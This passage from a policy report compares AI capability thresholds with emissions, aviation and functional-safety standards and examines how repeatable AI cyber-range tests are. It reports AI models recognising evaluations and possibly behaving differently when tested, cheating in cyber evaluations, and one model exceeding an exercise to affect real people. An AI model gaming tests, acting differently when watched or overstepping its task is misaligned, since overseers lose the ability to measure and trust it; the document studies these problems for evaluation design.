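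Thresholds stated in words leave room for caution. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had reached that level. It had earlier treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence, and Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. A numeric threshold could also allow such caution, but only if its drafters decided in advance how to handle uncertain measurements.

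The same flexibility can weaken a threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that, on a literal reading, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave the significant help that its upper biology threshold describes. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording. That judgement may well be right, but an outside auditor with only the text could have reached the opposite one. Version 3.2 also stopped specifying in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed the threshold, and instead calls for "a compelling argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely.

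OpenAI's wording may change as well. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes its thresholds as ones the company can measure, although the Critical cyber level is stated in words. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices meet Californian and European law and takes its definition of "systemic" risk from the two laws. The older framework remained the foundation. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite of the older framework was under way. OpenAI was still using that framework when it classified Astra in September.

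xAI and Magic, the two exceptions that METR identified, show what happens when a company does write down a number. Under xAI's framework of August 2025, a model may go into use if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, on subjects such as biological weapons, and gives dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised in 2024 to begin full testing for dangerous capabilities once a model passed 50% on a public programming benchmark.

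These numbers can be checked, but they measure different things. Magic's number is a first filter, much like a compute threshold. xAI's answer rate measures whether the safeguards work, so a very dangerous model can pass if it refuses reliably. The rate also depends on who writes the queries. A model that answers 8 out of 100 queries fails, but adding 100 queries that it always refuses lowers the rate to 4%, and the model passes. An agreed set of queries would remove that loophole, and standards committees routinely do this kind of work.

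### What experts thought of the options

Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to their survey in autumn 2024, and the OECD and Oxford researchers published the results in August 2025. Agreement that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least use numeric ranges, averaged only 0.62 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.56 for verification by outsiders. These answers are somewhat at odds, since outsiders will struggle to verify a threshold such as "meaningful" help. Respondents may have thought that an independent expert could check a verbal threshold, or they may have doubted that anyone yet had a number worth checking.

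The statement that some thresholds should use training compute divided respondents more than any other of the survey's 98 statements, with an average score of 0.28. Respondents were more comfortable using compute to select models for closer scrutiny (0.68), and agreed that compute should not be the only basis for deciding whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20).

People in the private sector saw several of these matters differently.

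| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute to select models for further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |
| Weak tests make capability thresholds hard to set and check | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| Notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |

Schuett and colleagues give no reason for the gaps. Self-interest would explain much of the pattern. A compute threshold imposes costs on a company before anyone has shown that its model is dangerous. To derive capability thresholds from risk, someone must first state how much risk is acceptable, and if an outsider does so, the company has less freedom to choose its own trigger. Developers also run capability tests themselves, which might explain why private-sector respondents had more confidence in those tests.

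Experience is another possible reason. People who train models know how much capability can improve without extra compute, and McCandlish's later disclosure supports them on that point. They may also have tried to estimate risks and found the results too uncertain to use. The survey results are not enough to separate these explanations. Respondents were not asked to explain their answers to individual statements, and the private-sector group had at most about 25 people, some of whom may not have worked for companies that build frontier models.

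## Vehicle emissions, where committees write the test and legislators write the limit

Under one proposal for AI, committees would write the test and a public authority would set the limit. European car makers have worked under roughly this arrangement for decades.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, set exhaust limits in law, in grams or milligrams of pollutant per kilometre. Engineers and officials write most of the test in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). ISO supplies supporting methods, such as one for measuring a car's air and rolling resistance on the road. When the forum adopted a worldwide laboratory test for cars in 2014, it left out limit values so that countries could agree on the test without agreeing on how clean cars should be. The European Commission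 then writes the detailed test rules into EU law. The 2025 draft of the newest rules often refers to UN regulations, according to Ricardo, an engineering consultancy.

The table gives the limits for nitrogen oxides (NOx), lung-damaging gases that diesel engines produce in large amounts.

| Standard | Applies to new diesel car types from | NOx limit (mg/km) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 | 2000 | 500 | |
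| Euro 4 | 2005 | 250 | −50% |
| Euro 5 | 2009 | 180 | −28% |
| Euro 6 | 2014 | 80 | −56% |
| Euro 7 | November 2026 | 80 | None |

Legislators cut the limit by 84% between Euro 3 and Euro 6. The European Commission (2022) proposed lowering it to 60 mg/km for Euro 7, but the final law kept the Euro 6 exhaust limits for cars and vans (Drive, *European Union formally passes strict Euro 7 emissions rules into law*). Choosing between 60 and the existing 80 mg/km meant deciding how much more manufacturers and buyers should pay for cleaner air, which no test procedure can settle.

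### The laboratory test, and how Volkswagen beat it

In the laboratory, technicians put the car on rollers that resist its wheels as the air and the road would. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, called the driving cycle, while instruments sample the exhaust. The result is the mass of NOx divided by the distance. The old European cycle covered 11 km in just under 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and a top speed of 120 km/h. The worldwide cycle, which replaced it for new car types in 2017, covers about 23 km in 30 minutes and accelerates harder. A car that emits 1.86 grams of NOx over 23.25 km is exactly at the Euro 6 limit.

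A fixed cycle lets two laboratories compare results, but it also means the manufacturer knows in advance exactly how the car will be driven. Volkswagen exploited this in the United States, where regulators also used fixed laboratory cycles. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. The software recognized a test from signals such as speed, engine running time and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers.

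In normal driving, the cars with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, and those with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times. The US limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. Forty times that is about 1.7 grams per kilometre, more than three times what Euro 3 allowed in 2000.

Regulators' own routine testing missed this. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), measured high emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use in 2014, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts. EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015 and announced a week later that it would start screening for such software. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in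 civil claims.

A stricter limit would have done little while the software could recognise the test. AI models that recognise evaluations pose the same difficulty. Even without cheating, a manufacturer can tune a car so that it does well on a known test cycle but badly elsewhere. AECC's *Status of Euro 7*, from an association of emission-control equipment makers, notes that a rule's strictness depends on both its limits and its test conditions, so rules in different regions cannot be compared directly.

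### The conformity factor

Europe responded by adding a test on public roads. A tester attaches portable instruments to the car and drives for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on country roads and on motorways. Traffic, weather and driving style vary from trip to trip, which makes the test hard for the car's software to detect but also makes the results less repeatable. The portable instruments are also less accurate than laboratory ones.

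To allow for this, the Commission multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor". A technical committee of national officials approved the factors in October 2015, and the Commission put them into a regulation in 2016. The committee was not a consensus standards body like those at ISO, since it decided by qualified majority, but it had a similar task: to turn a limit into a workable test. It allowed a factor of 2.1 for a transition period and 1.5 afterwards:

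80 mg/km × 2.1 = 168 mg/km

80 mg/km × 1.5 = 120 mg/km

The first figure is only 7% below the Euro 5 limit of 180 mg/km, although legislators had voted for a cut of 56%. DW reported that the Commission justified the allowance by citing statistical and technical uncertainties in road tests, but these explain only part of it. The permanent factor of 1.5, which was meant to cover measurement error, added 40 mg/km to the limit. The transitional factor added 88, so the other 48 gave manufacturers time to adapt. BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* attributes the extra time to industry lobbying. Even the 40 was generous by later standards, since the Commission reduced the permanent factor to 1.43 before it took effect and to 1.1 in 2023, which allows a total of 88 mg/km. Better instruments account for some of that reduction.

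The original conformity factors can reasonably be defended because they tightened control of what came out of the exhaust, even though they loosened the limit in the law. A car that emitted 80 mg/km in the laboratory and 500 on the road would have passed under the old rules. To pass a road test at 168, its manufacturer would have to cut its road emissions by two thirds. The European Parliament also had a chance to block the factors, but a motion to object failed by 323 votes to 317 in February 2016.

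Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the regulation. In December 2018, DW reported, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no authority to change the Euro 6 limits when it introduced the road test. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice set the ruling aside because the regulation did not directly concern the three cities, so they could not sue. *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) explains that the regulation governed which new vehicles manufacturers could sell and did not stop cities from restricting traffic. The Court of Justice did not decide whether the Commission may set a tolerance that more than doubles a legislated limit.

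The same thing could happen with an AI threshold. Suppose a legislature required a safeguard for any model that solves more than 20 of the 50 tasks in a test, and left the testing rules to a committee. If the committee allowed a factor of 2.1 for variation between runs, the safeguard would apply only to models that solve more than 42 tasks. Every committee member could sincerely regard the choice of factor as a technical decision. To keep control of its limit, the legislature would have to cap the factor itself, or require the committee to base it on measured error and review it as the measurements improve.

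### A committee that did agree the number

An expert committee chose the limit as well as the test for aircraft carbon dioxide emissions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, asked for a standard in 2010. Its Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection unanimously recommended one in February 2016 after six years of work, according to Air & Cosmos International's *ICAO Council adopts new CO2 emissions standard*. ICAO's Council of 36 states adopted it in March 2017.

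*Overview of the Thirteenth Cycle of the Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection* (Lunter and Dickson, 2025) lists 33 member states and 22 observers, which take part in the committee's work but not in the final decision. More than 1,200 experts contribute, many of them from industry. So manufacturers help write the analysis, but governments choose the limit, in discussions that remain private until the Council approves the results.

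The quantity is fuel burned per kilometre at cruising speed, adjusted for the size of the cabin:

metric value = (1/SAR) averaged over three weights ÷ RGF^0.24

SAR, or specific air range, is the distance an aircraft flies on a unit of fuel, so 1/SAR is fuel per unit of distance. RGF measures cabin floor area. Because 2^0.24 is about 1.18, an aircraft with twice the cabin area can burn 18% more fuel per kilometre and get the same value. The limit also rises with the aircraft's maximum take-off weight, so a large airliner does not have to meet the same limit as a business jet.

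ICAO's *Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2026) describes how the committee's working groups prepared the first tightening of this limit. They first agreed that "technically feasible" meant technology that manufacturers expected to have tested and qualified for flight by 2029. They then drew up seven possible limits for new designs of large aircraft, from 3% to 17% below the existing one, and manufacturers reported which aircraft they could modify to meet each. According to Owen's *Emissions Technical* (2025), 76% of aircraft would pass the mildest option without modification, and 38% would pass the fourth, which was 9% below the existing limit.

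The committee settled on 10% for large aircraft and 3% for small ones. The 10% figure lies midway between two of the modelled options. The groups had asked manufacturers about such midpoints but had not rerun the cost models for them, so the final figure looks more like a compromise than a calculated result. The groups also refused to combine noise and carbon dioxide into a single score, because that would have meant "making a policy value judgement" that might differ between countries. They reported the results side by side and left member states to weigh them.

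Several conditions made agreement easier. Engineers already knew how to measure fuel burn, and they had a fleet of existing aircraft to compare. Boeing and Airbus dominated the market for large aircraft. Manufacturers also needed a common limit, because they sell aircraft worldwide and would rather meet one limit than argue with dozens of regulators. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind ICAO, each country must accept another's airworthiness certificates if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. EPA (2020) warned that countries could ban aircraft that fell short.

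Airlines also want to save fuel, so commercial pressure moves aircraft further below the limit each year. AI lacks this advantage because customers pay for more capable models and ordinary progress moves products towards a capability limit.

The data were a weakness of the 2026 analysis. Of its 156 aircraft entries, 115 used fuel figures from the manufacturers, 20 used figures from a commercial simulation model, and only two used a regulator's database of certified values. The rest needed no fuel figure.

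### How strict was it?

Critics said the 2016 limit required almost nothing. In 2013 the committee had decided to consider only technology that would be ready to fly by 2016. The International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation, a group of environmental organisations with observer status, argued in *ICAO's CO2 Standard for New Aircraft* that every new type certified after 2020 would therefore meet the limit anyway. Transport & Environment added in *UN agency's aircraft CO2 standard 'ineffective', says environmental group* that industry had controlled the data and that the United States had wanted a stricter limit than Europe did.

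The numbers support much of this criticism. A reference page on aviation efficiency rules, *International*, gives the requirement as a 4% cut in fuel consumption by 2028 from the 2015 average. The coalition cites an average improvement of about 1% a year without any standard, which would be about 12% over those 13 years. The average newly delivered airliner already complied, according to ICCT's *U.S. Passenger Jets under ICAO's CO2 Standard, 2018-2038*, and a limit that most products already meet is the easiest kind to adopt unanimously.

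ICAO's defenders do not really dispute that the limit followed the market. Twelve US states and several environmental groups sued EPA for copying it into American law, and lost in the D.C. Circuit (*State of California, et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2023). The judgment describes the standard as "technology following", meaning it reflects what existing aircraft achieve. EPA argued that almost three quarters of aircraft emissions came from aircraft beyond the reach of US regulators, so a weaker limit that every country recognised could achieve more than a strict American one. The court found this reasonable. ICAO's standards are also minimums, and a country may set stricter ones if it notifies the organisation. Owen says the limit on models already in production had the more modest purpose of preventing backsliding and ending production of the least efficient ones.

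The first limit did at least make a second one possible. In March 2026, ICAO adopted the 10% cut for new designs, which takes effect at the end of 2031. A year earlier, ICCT had called for 15% and estimated that the limit due in 2028 lagged the best technology by about a decade. Manufacturers have introduced fewer than one new design a year since 2020, so the limit for models already in production may matter more. That limit tightens in 2035. For aircraft between 70 and 115 tonnes, which include most versions of the Airbus A320neo and Boeing 737 MAX, it will then equal the limit ICAO set for new designs from 2020.

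## Whether tests of dangerous AI capabilities give repeatable readings

The aviation committee could argue over percentages because its members already knew how to measure fuel burn. A committee on AI capabilities would first have to agree on how to measure them.

Standards committees want a test method to be repeatable, reproducible and valid. A test is repeatable if one laboratory, using the same staff and equipment, gets nearly the same result each time it tests the same thing. It is reproducible if other laboratories also get nearly that result. A test of dangerous AI capabilities is valid if its result tracks the harm a model could do outside the laboratory. A repeatable test may not be valid. For example, Volkswagen's diesel cars gave repeatable emissions readings in laboratory tests, but those readings did not predict their emissions on the road.

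### The Zero Energy range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges, such as TLO, the 32-step corporate network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far. The two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Unlike TLO's designers, Zero Energy's did not plant a route for an attacker to find.

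The range imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a security firm helped to build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its defences. AISI gave the model nothing but its objective, which was to recover the scrambled password of the administrator account that controls the research network.

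| Condition | In Zero Energy | Probable effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model's safeguards | Switched off | Helps |
| Starting point | A machine with network access but no login for the company's systems | Helps, compared with starting outside |
| Defenders | Automated protection on each machine, but nobody watching or responding | Helps |
| Windows password protection | One important feature switched off for technical reasons | Helps |
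| Router | A setup error let the model fake connections from inside the network | Helps |
| Company network | Small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems | Unclear |
| Support for the model | No human guidance; better supporting software or a bigger budget might have improved results | Hinders |

How strongly success in "every completed run" shows that a result is repeatable depends on the number of runs. Five successes in five runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 55%. Ten successes in ten runs would raise that lower bound to 74%. A model that fails all five of its runs could still have a true success rate as high as 45%. A standard would also have to define "completed", because a run that crashes after 30 hours could be counted as a failure or excluded.

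The difference between the models is more certain than either model's success rate. If two equally able models had five runs each and five of the ten runs succeeded, the chance that all five successes came from the newer model would be 1 in 252. A few runs can therefore distinguish two models when one scores very high and the other very low.

Scores in the middle are much less repeatable. Mythos Preview rose from three completions in ten on TLO to six between two saved versions of the model, but a model with a constant success rate of 45% would produce two sets of ten that differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. A news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, gives GPT-5.5 three successes in ten on the same range, while Anterola and colleagues give it two. If a rule required safeguards at a 30% success rate, that one-run difference would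 determine whether GPT-5.5 needed them.

More attempts can make a result more repeatable, so repeatability within one laboratory is mostly a question of money. A hundred runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 would come to about $17,000 and narrow the margin of error to about ten percentage points either way. AISI has also published a tool that repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable. A standard could likewise specify the precision it needs instead of a number of attempts.

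### Where two careful testers part ways

Reproducibility is harder, because competent laboratories can make different choices at every step of an evaluation.

Testers may choose different tasks. Irregular, a security company, compared the same two models that AISI found so far apart. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model averaged 100% on individual network-attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. The testers' results differed without either making a mistake, because Irregular's tasks in this category were already easy for the older model and left little room to show improvement. The age of the tasks also matters. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench fell to 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark with flaws from the previous three months.

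Testers may also use the same word for different targets. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets". Zero Energy was also hardened, but not fully, because it lacked defenders and its password protection was disabled. OpenAI uses "hardened" in its Critical threshold without a technical specification, so whether a model has crossed the threshold could depend on the definition of that word.

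A model's score can also depend on its tools and the test setup. A model usually works inside a "harness", software that lets it run commands and keep track of a long task, and a better harness can raise its score. AISI used to give models internet access in its cyber tests. Other testers withhold it, partly because a model might look up the answers. A laboratory can also be wrong about its own setup. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which an outside partner's configuration error connected Claude models to the open internet, although the instructions had told them they were in a simulation without access. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four.

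Zero Energy's router error raises the same problem, because it let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. A second laboratory that built the network without the error would run a harder test under the same name.

The compute budget can greatly change a test's result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A tester who stopped every run after 24 hours would have cut off at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs and reported a success rate of 50% or less, instead of 100%. AISI found that raising such caps changes both a model's measured capability and how fast the field seems to advance.

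Testers also adjust prompts and settings to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. If they tune these on the same tasks they use for the final score, the score will be too high. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes, suggests reserving 20% to 30% of tasks for the final evaluation, as a rule of thumb. That would leave 10 to 15 of the 50 tasks in the hypothetical test T. To report a score out of 50, the committee would need about 170 to 250 tasks in all.

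Finally, evaluators have to turn attempts into a score. For example, a model might have a 20% chance of solving each task in test T on any one attempt and get five attempts at each.

| Scoring rule | Expected score out of 50 | Above the limit of 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 10 | No |
| Count a task if any attempt succeeds | 34 | Yes |
| Count a task if most attempts succeed | 3 | No |

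All three scores could come from the same transcripts. Counting a single success as a pass suits a threat in which an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, while averaging suits one in which a failed attempt would alert defenders. The committee would have to agree on which threat it was addressing before it could choose a scoring method.

A standard would also need a rule on cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. If a model reads a solution file that the tester left behind, the result is little evidence of its hacking ability. The router error is less clear-cut, since real companies also misconfigure routers and real attackers exploit the mistakes.

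### A pass mark from December 2025

A committee setting a threshold in December 2025 could not have used Zero Energy, because AISI built its harder ranges after April 2026. The committee might instead have chosen a range like TLO and required extra safeguards for any model that finished it. Mythos Preview would have crossed that threshold within about four months. By the end of 2026, the threshold would have put a model that sometimes beat a small, weakly defended network in the same class as one that reliably beat a far stronger network.

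The threshold would still have been useful, because it would have triggered safeguards about eight months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. But its usefulness would have depended heavily on the success rate the committee chose. If the committee had set the threshold at success in half of all attempts, the first version of Mythos Preview would not have triggered extra safeguards.

Forecasts would not have helped much in setting a lasting threshold. AISI estimates models' "time horizons", the length of the tasks they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long those tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then beat that trend as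 well. In one year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the older rate and 5.9-fold at the newer one. Over the 36 months that ISO and IEC allow for a project to reach approval, it would grow about 23-fold at the older rate and 200-fold at the newer one.

Those estimates also assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, about 3% of what GPT-6.2 Astra used in a median Zero Energy run. Even the people who built Zero Energy misjudged how long it would last. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". (The headline's five hours is presumably one fast run, given the median of 15.4.)

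A completed run of Zero Energy is good evidence that a model can carry out a difficult intrusion alone but, as with TLO, it gives no estimate of expected harm. Most of the known differences from a real company's defences made Zero Energy easier, but a real company may also have weaknesses such as forgotten servers and staff who click on malicious links. AISI pointed out that a network without cloud services is unusual today, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

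### When the model recognises the test

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test may do so on every run, so repeating the test will not expose it. This problem appears to be growing. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent inside a sealed test environment had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a later test because of better training or because they realised they were being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

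Testers can check a model's written reasoning for remarks about testing, but NAAIMES cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. It treats measuring this unspoken awareness as an open research problem.

A model that recognises a test may hold back and fail, but it cannot break into Zero Energy unless it is able to. So once testers have ruled out cheating, the Astra results are strong evidence of capability, while GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence of its absence. A standard could reflect this by accepting one well-documented success as proof that a model has a capability, and requiring much more evidence before a developer may claim that a model lacks it.

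Testing cars on public roads made it harder for their software to recognise a test, but more realistic AI tests can harm bystanders. AISI deliberately enabled internet access when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, as described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, which makes them safer but easier for a model to distinguish from real use.

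Expert reviewers can compensate for some of these weaknesses, but they may interpret the same evidence differently. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Methods that might produce a "low" rating even when the risk is higher are a poor basis for enforcing a limit.

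The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. METR got much more data for a second review in November, on the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. More access did not produce a clear reading. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Other experts cannot easily check which interpretation is better, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

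### Agreement on method

Governments have begun to agree on how to test. The network behind the NAAIMES guidance has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The network published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026 and finished its first full guidance in July. Five months is very fast by ISO's standards, although a network of government institutes, unlike ISO, does not have to hold an international ballot.

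Under the guidance, testers should define what they are measuring before they start, run several trials of each task, report uncertainty, and check automated grading against human judgement. They should always score different models' answers in the same way, but whether they use the same prompts and settings should depend on the purpose of the test. Identical prompts simplify comparison, though a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. A committee writing a dangerous-capability test would probably want each model's best performance. It would then have to standardise the effort put into elicitation instead of the prompt, and effort is harder to specify.

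The guidance is also narrow. It covers automatically graded questions and leaves out tests of AI agents, human uplift studies, the construction of new tests and the interpretation of results. Zero Energy falls outside it, as would most of the evidence for a cyber threshold. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will turn to agents next.

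Developers want some of the same information on record. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what outside evaluators of frontier models should disclose: the system they tested, its tools and harness, their elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks they made on the results. AISI published most of this for Zero Energy, so outsiders can see that a 24-hour cap would have changed the outcome. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical assessment criteria. The company takes part in SC 42 as well, where a proposed test-method project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, could turn some of these practices into a standard.

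In biology, NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) is working on how to compare different organisations' evaluations. It separates tests of a model from tests of a complete system, its safeguards or its effect on human performance. This distinction would at least stop a committee from treating xAI's refusal rate and Anthropic's uplift ratio as measurements of the same thing.

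Secrecy will limit how well laboratories can check each other's results. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive biological, chemical and cyber test material, because publishing it could help attackers or let developers train on the answers. Other laboratories could not then repeat the test from the published account. A trusted laboratory could instead hold the tasks and share them with a few others, which would each test the same model separately and compare results. AISI and its American counterpart examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in 2026, but a joint assessment produces one shared finding, and checking reproducibility requires at least two independent ones.

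Consensus is closer on testing methods than on capability limits, since ten governments have endorsed common testing practices and no comparable group has endorsed a limit. So far, the governments agree mainly on what testers should consider and record, so two laboratories could follow the guidance and still choose different token budgets, numbers of attempts and scoring rules. A committee could easily require every tester to report the token budget beside the score. But its members could not fix that budget at 10 million or 100 million tokens without deciding how patient and well-funded an attacker the limit should guard against, which is already part of choosing the limit.

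## Safety integrity levels, with numbers for hardware and procedures for software

A committee that cannot agree on a limit may still agree on a numbered scale and let others choose a point on it. The committee behind IEC 61508, the main international standard on functional safety, did this. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronic systems acting when something goes wrong, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. The IEC published the standard in 1998 and revised it in 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

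IEC 61508 grew out of distrust of software. *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university textbook (Lundteigen, 2026), recounts that before the 1980s engineers built safety controls from simple relays, which they could understand and check. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted that they were fit for safety work, because a software fault could stay hidden until particular conditions triggered it. The standard set out general rules for using such controllers safely, and other committees have since adapted it for chemical plants, nuclear power, cars and other sectors.

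### The four levels

IEC 61508 grades each safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL. If a plant needs the function less than once a year on average, the measure is the probability that the function fails when needed. If the plant needs it more often or continuously, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
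|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns correspond because a year has 8,760 hours, or nearly 10⁴. If a plant needs a function once a year and the function fails one time in ten, it fails about once in ten years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. The one-in-ten probability and the hourly rate are each close to the upper end of SIL 1 in their columns.

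A function that fails more than one time in ten is too unreliable for the scale. If a plant would need a failure probability below 10⁻⁵, engineers usually treat the target as unrealistic and redesign the plant. Some industries rule out even SIL 4, but railways use it for many signalling functions because they have few other ways to reduce the risk.

### Who chooses the level

Suppose that the pressure in a tank would rise dangerously once in ten years, and that the tank would burst if nothing intervened. The company is willing to accept one burst in 20,000 years. It installs an automatic shut-off, which may fail on demand with a probability of at most:

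accepted rate ÷ unprotected rate = (1/20,000) ÷ (1/10) = 5 × 10⁻⁴

This is in the SIL 3 band. If the company accepted ten times the risk (one burst in 2,000 years), the answer would be 5 × 10⁻³, which is SIL 2. The tank and the hazard would be the same, but the company could build the shut-off to less demanding requirements.

The required level also depends on the estimate of the hazard. If analysts expected a dangerous rise in pressure once in 25 years instead of once in ten, the original target of 20,000 years would give 1.25 × 10⁻³, also SIL 2. Plant operators usually have records to support such estimates. In AI, the two earlier starting figures for cybercrime losses differ about thirtyfold, enough to move a target by one or two levels.

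The committee fixed the bands but did not choose the 20,000 years. Lundteigen explains that authorities, companies or society decide how much risk is acceptable, depending on the sector, although standards in some other fields do name a tolerable risk. BSI, Britain's national standards body, published a draft of the third edition for comment. The draft's scope excludes choosing the level for any particular sector, because that requires detailed knowledge of the sector.

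This division of labour probably made agreement easier. In the hypothetical vote on test T, eight countries objected because their producers would not meet the limit. No producer can fail a scale that has no limit attached, since a company whose shut-off reaches only SIL 1 can still sell it to plants that need SIL 1.

### Random and systematic failures

The numbers work best for random hardware failures, which happen when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable moment. Engineers can count failures among thousands of similar parts, estimate a rate and calculate how much a spare would help. If each of two shut-off channels fails one time in 50, and they fail independently, both fail one time in 2,500, so these two SIL 1 channels together have a failure probability in the SIL 3 band. Real systems gain less from a second channel, because a shared power supply or a flood can disable both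 at once.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, the design or the software. Every copy contains the same mistake and fails under the same conditions, so a spare copy does not help. Because software does not wear out, its faults are present from the first day, and the program fails when an input happens to reach one.

IEC 61508 therefore grades software by how it is developed. Part 3 lists techniques for specifying, designing and testing software, and its recommendations become stricter at higher levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Part 3 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software. Part 7 states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. A team working to SIL 3 shows an assessor which techniques it used, but does not have to show by measurement that its program fails less than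 once in a thousand demands.

One reason Lundteigen gives for having levels as well as probabilities is that a programmer can't work out from a failure probability which tools or working methods to use. The calculation also leaves out some kinds of failure. The level links how much risk reduction a plant needs to how much care its engineers must take.

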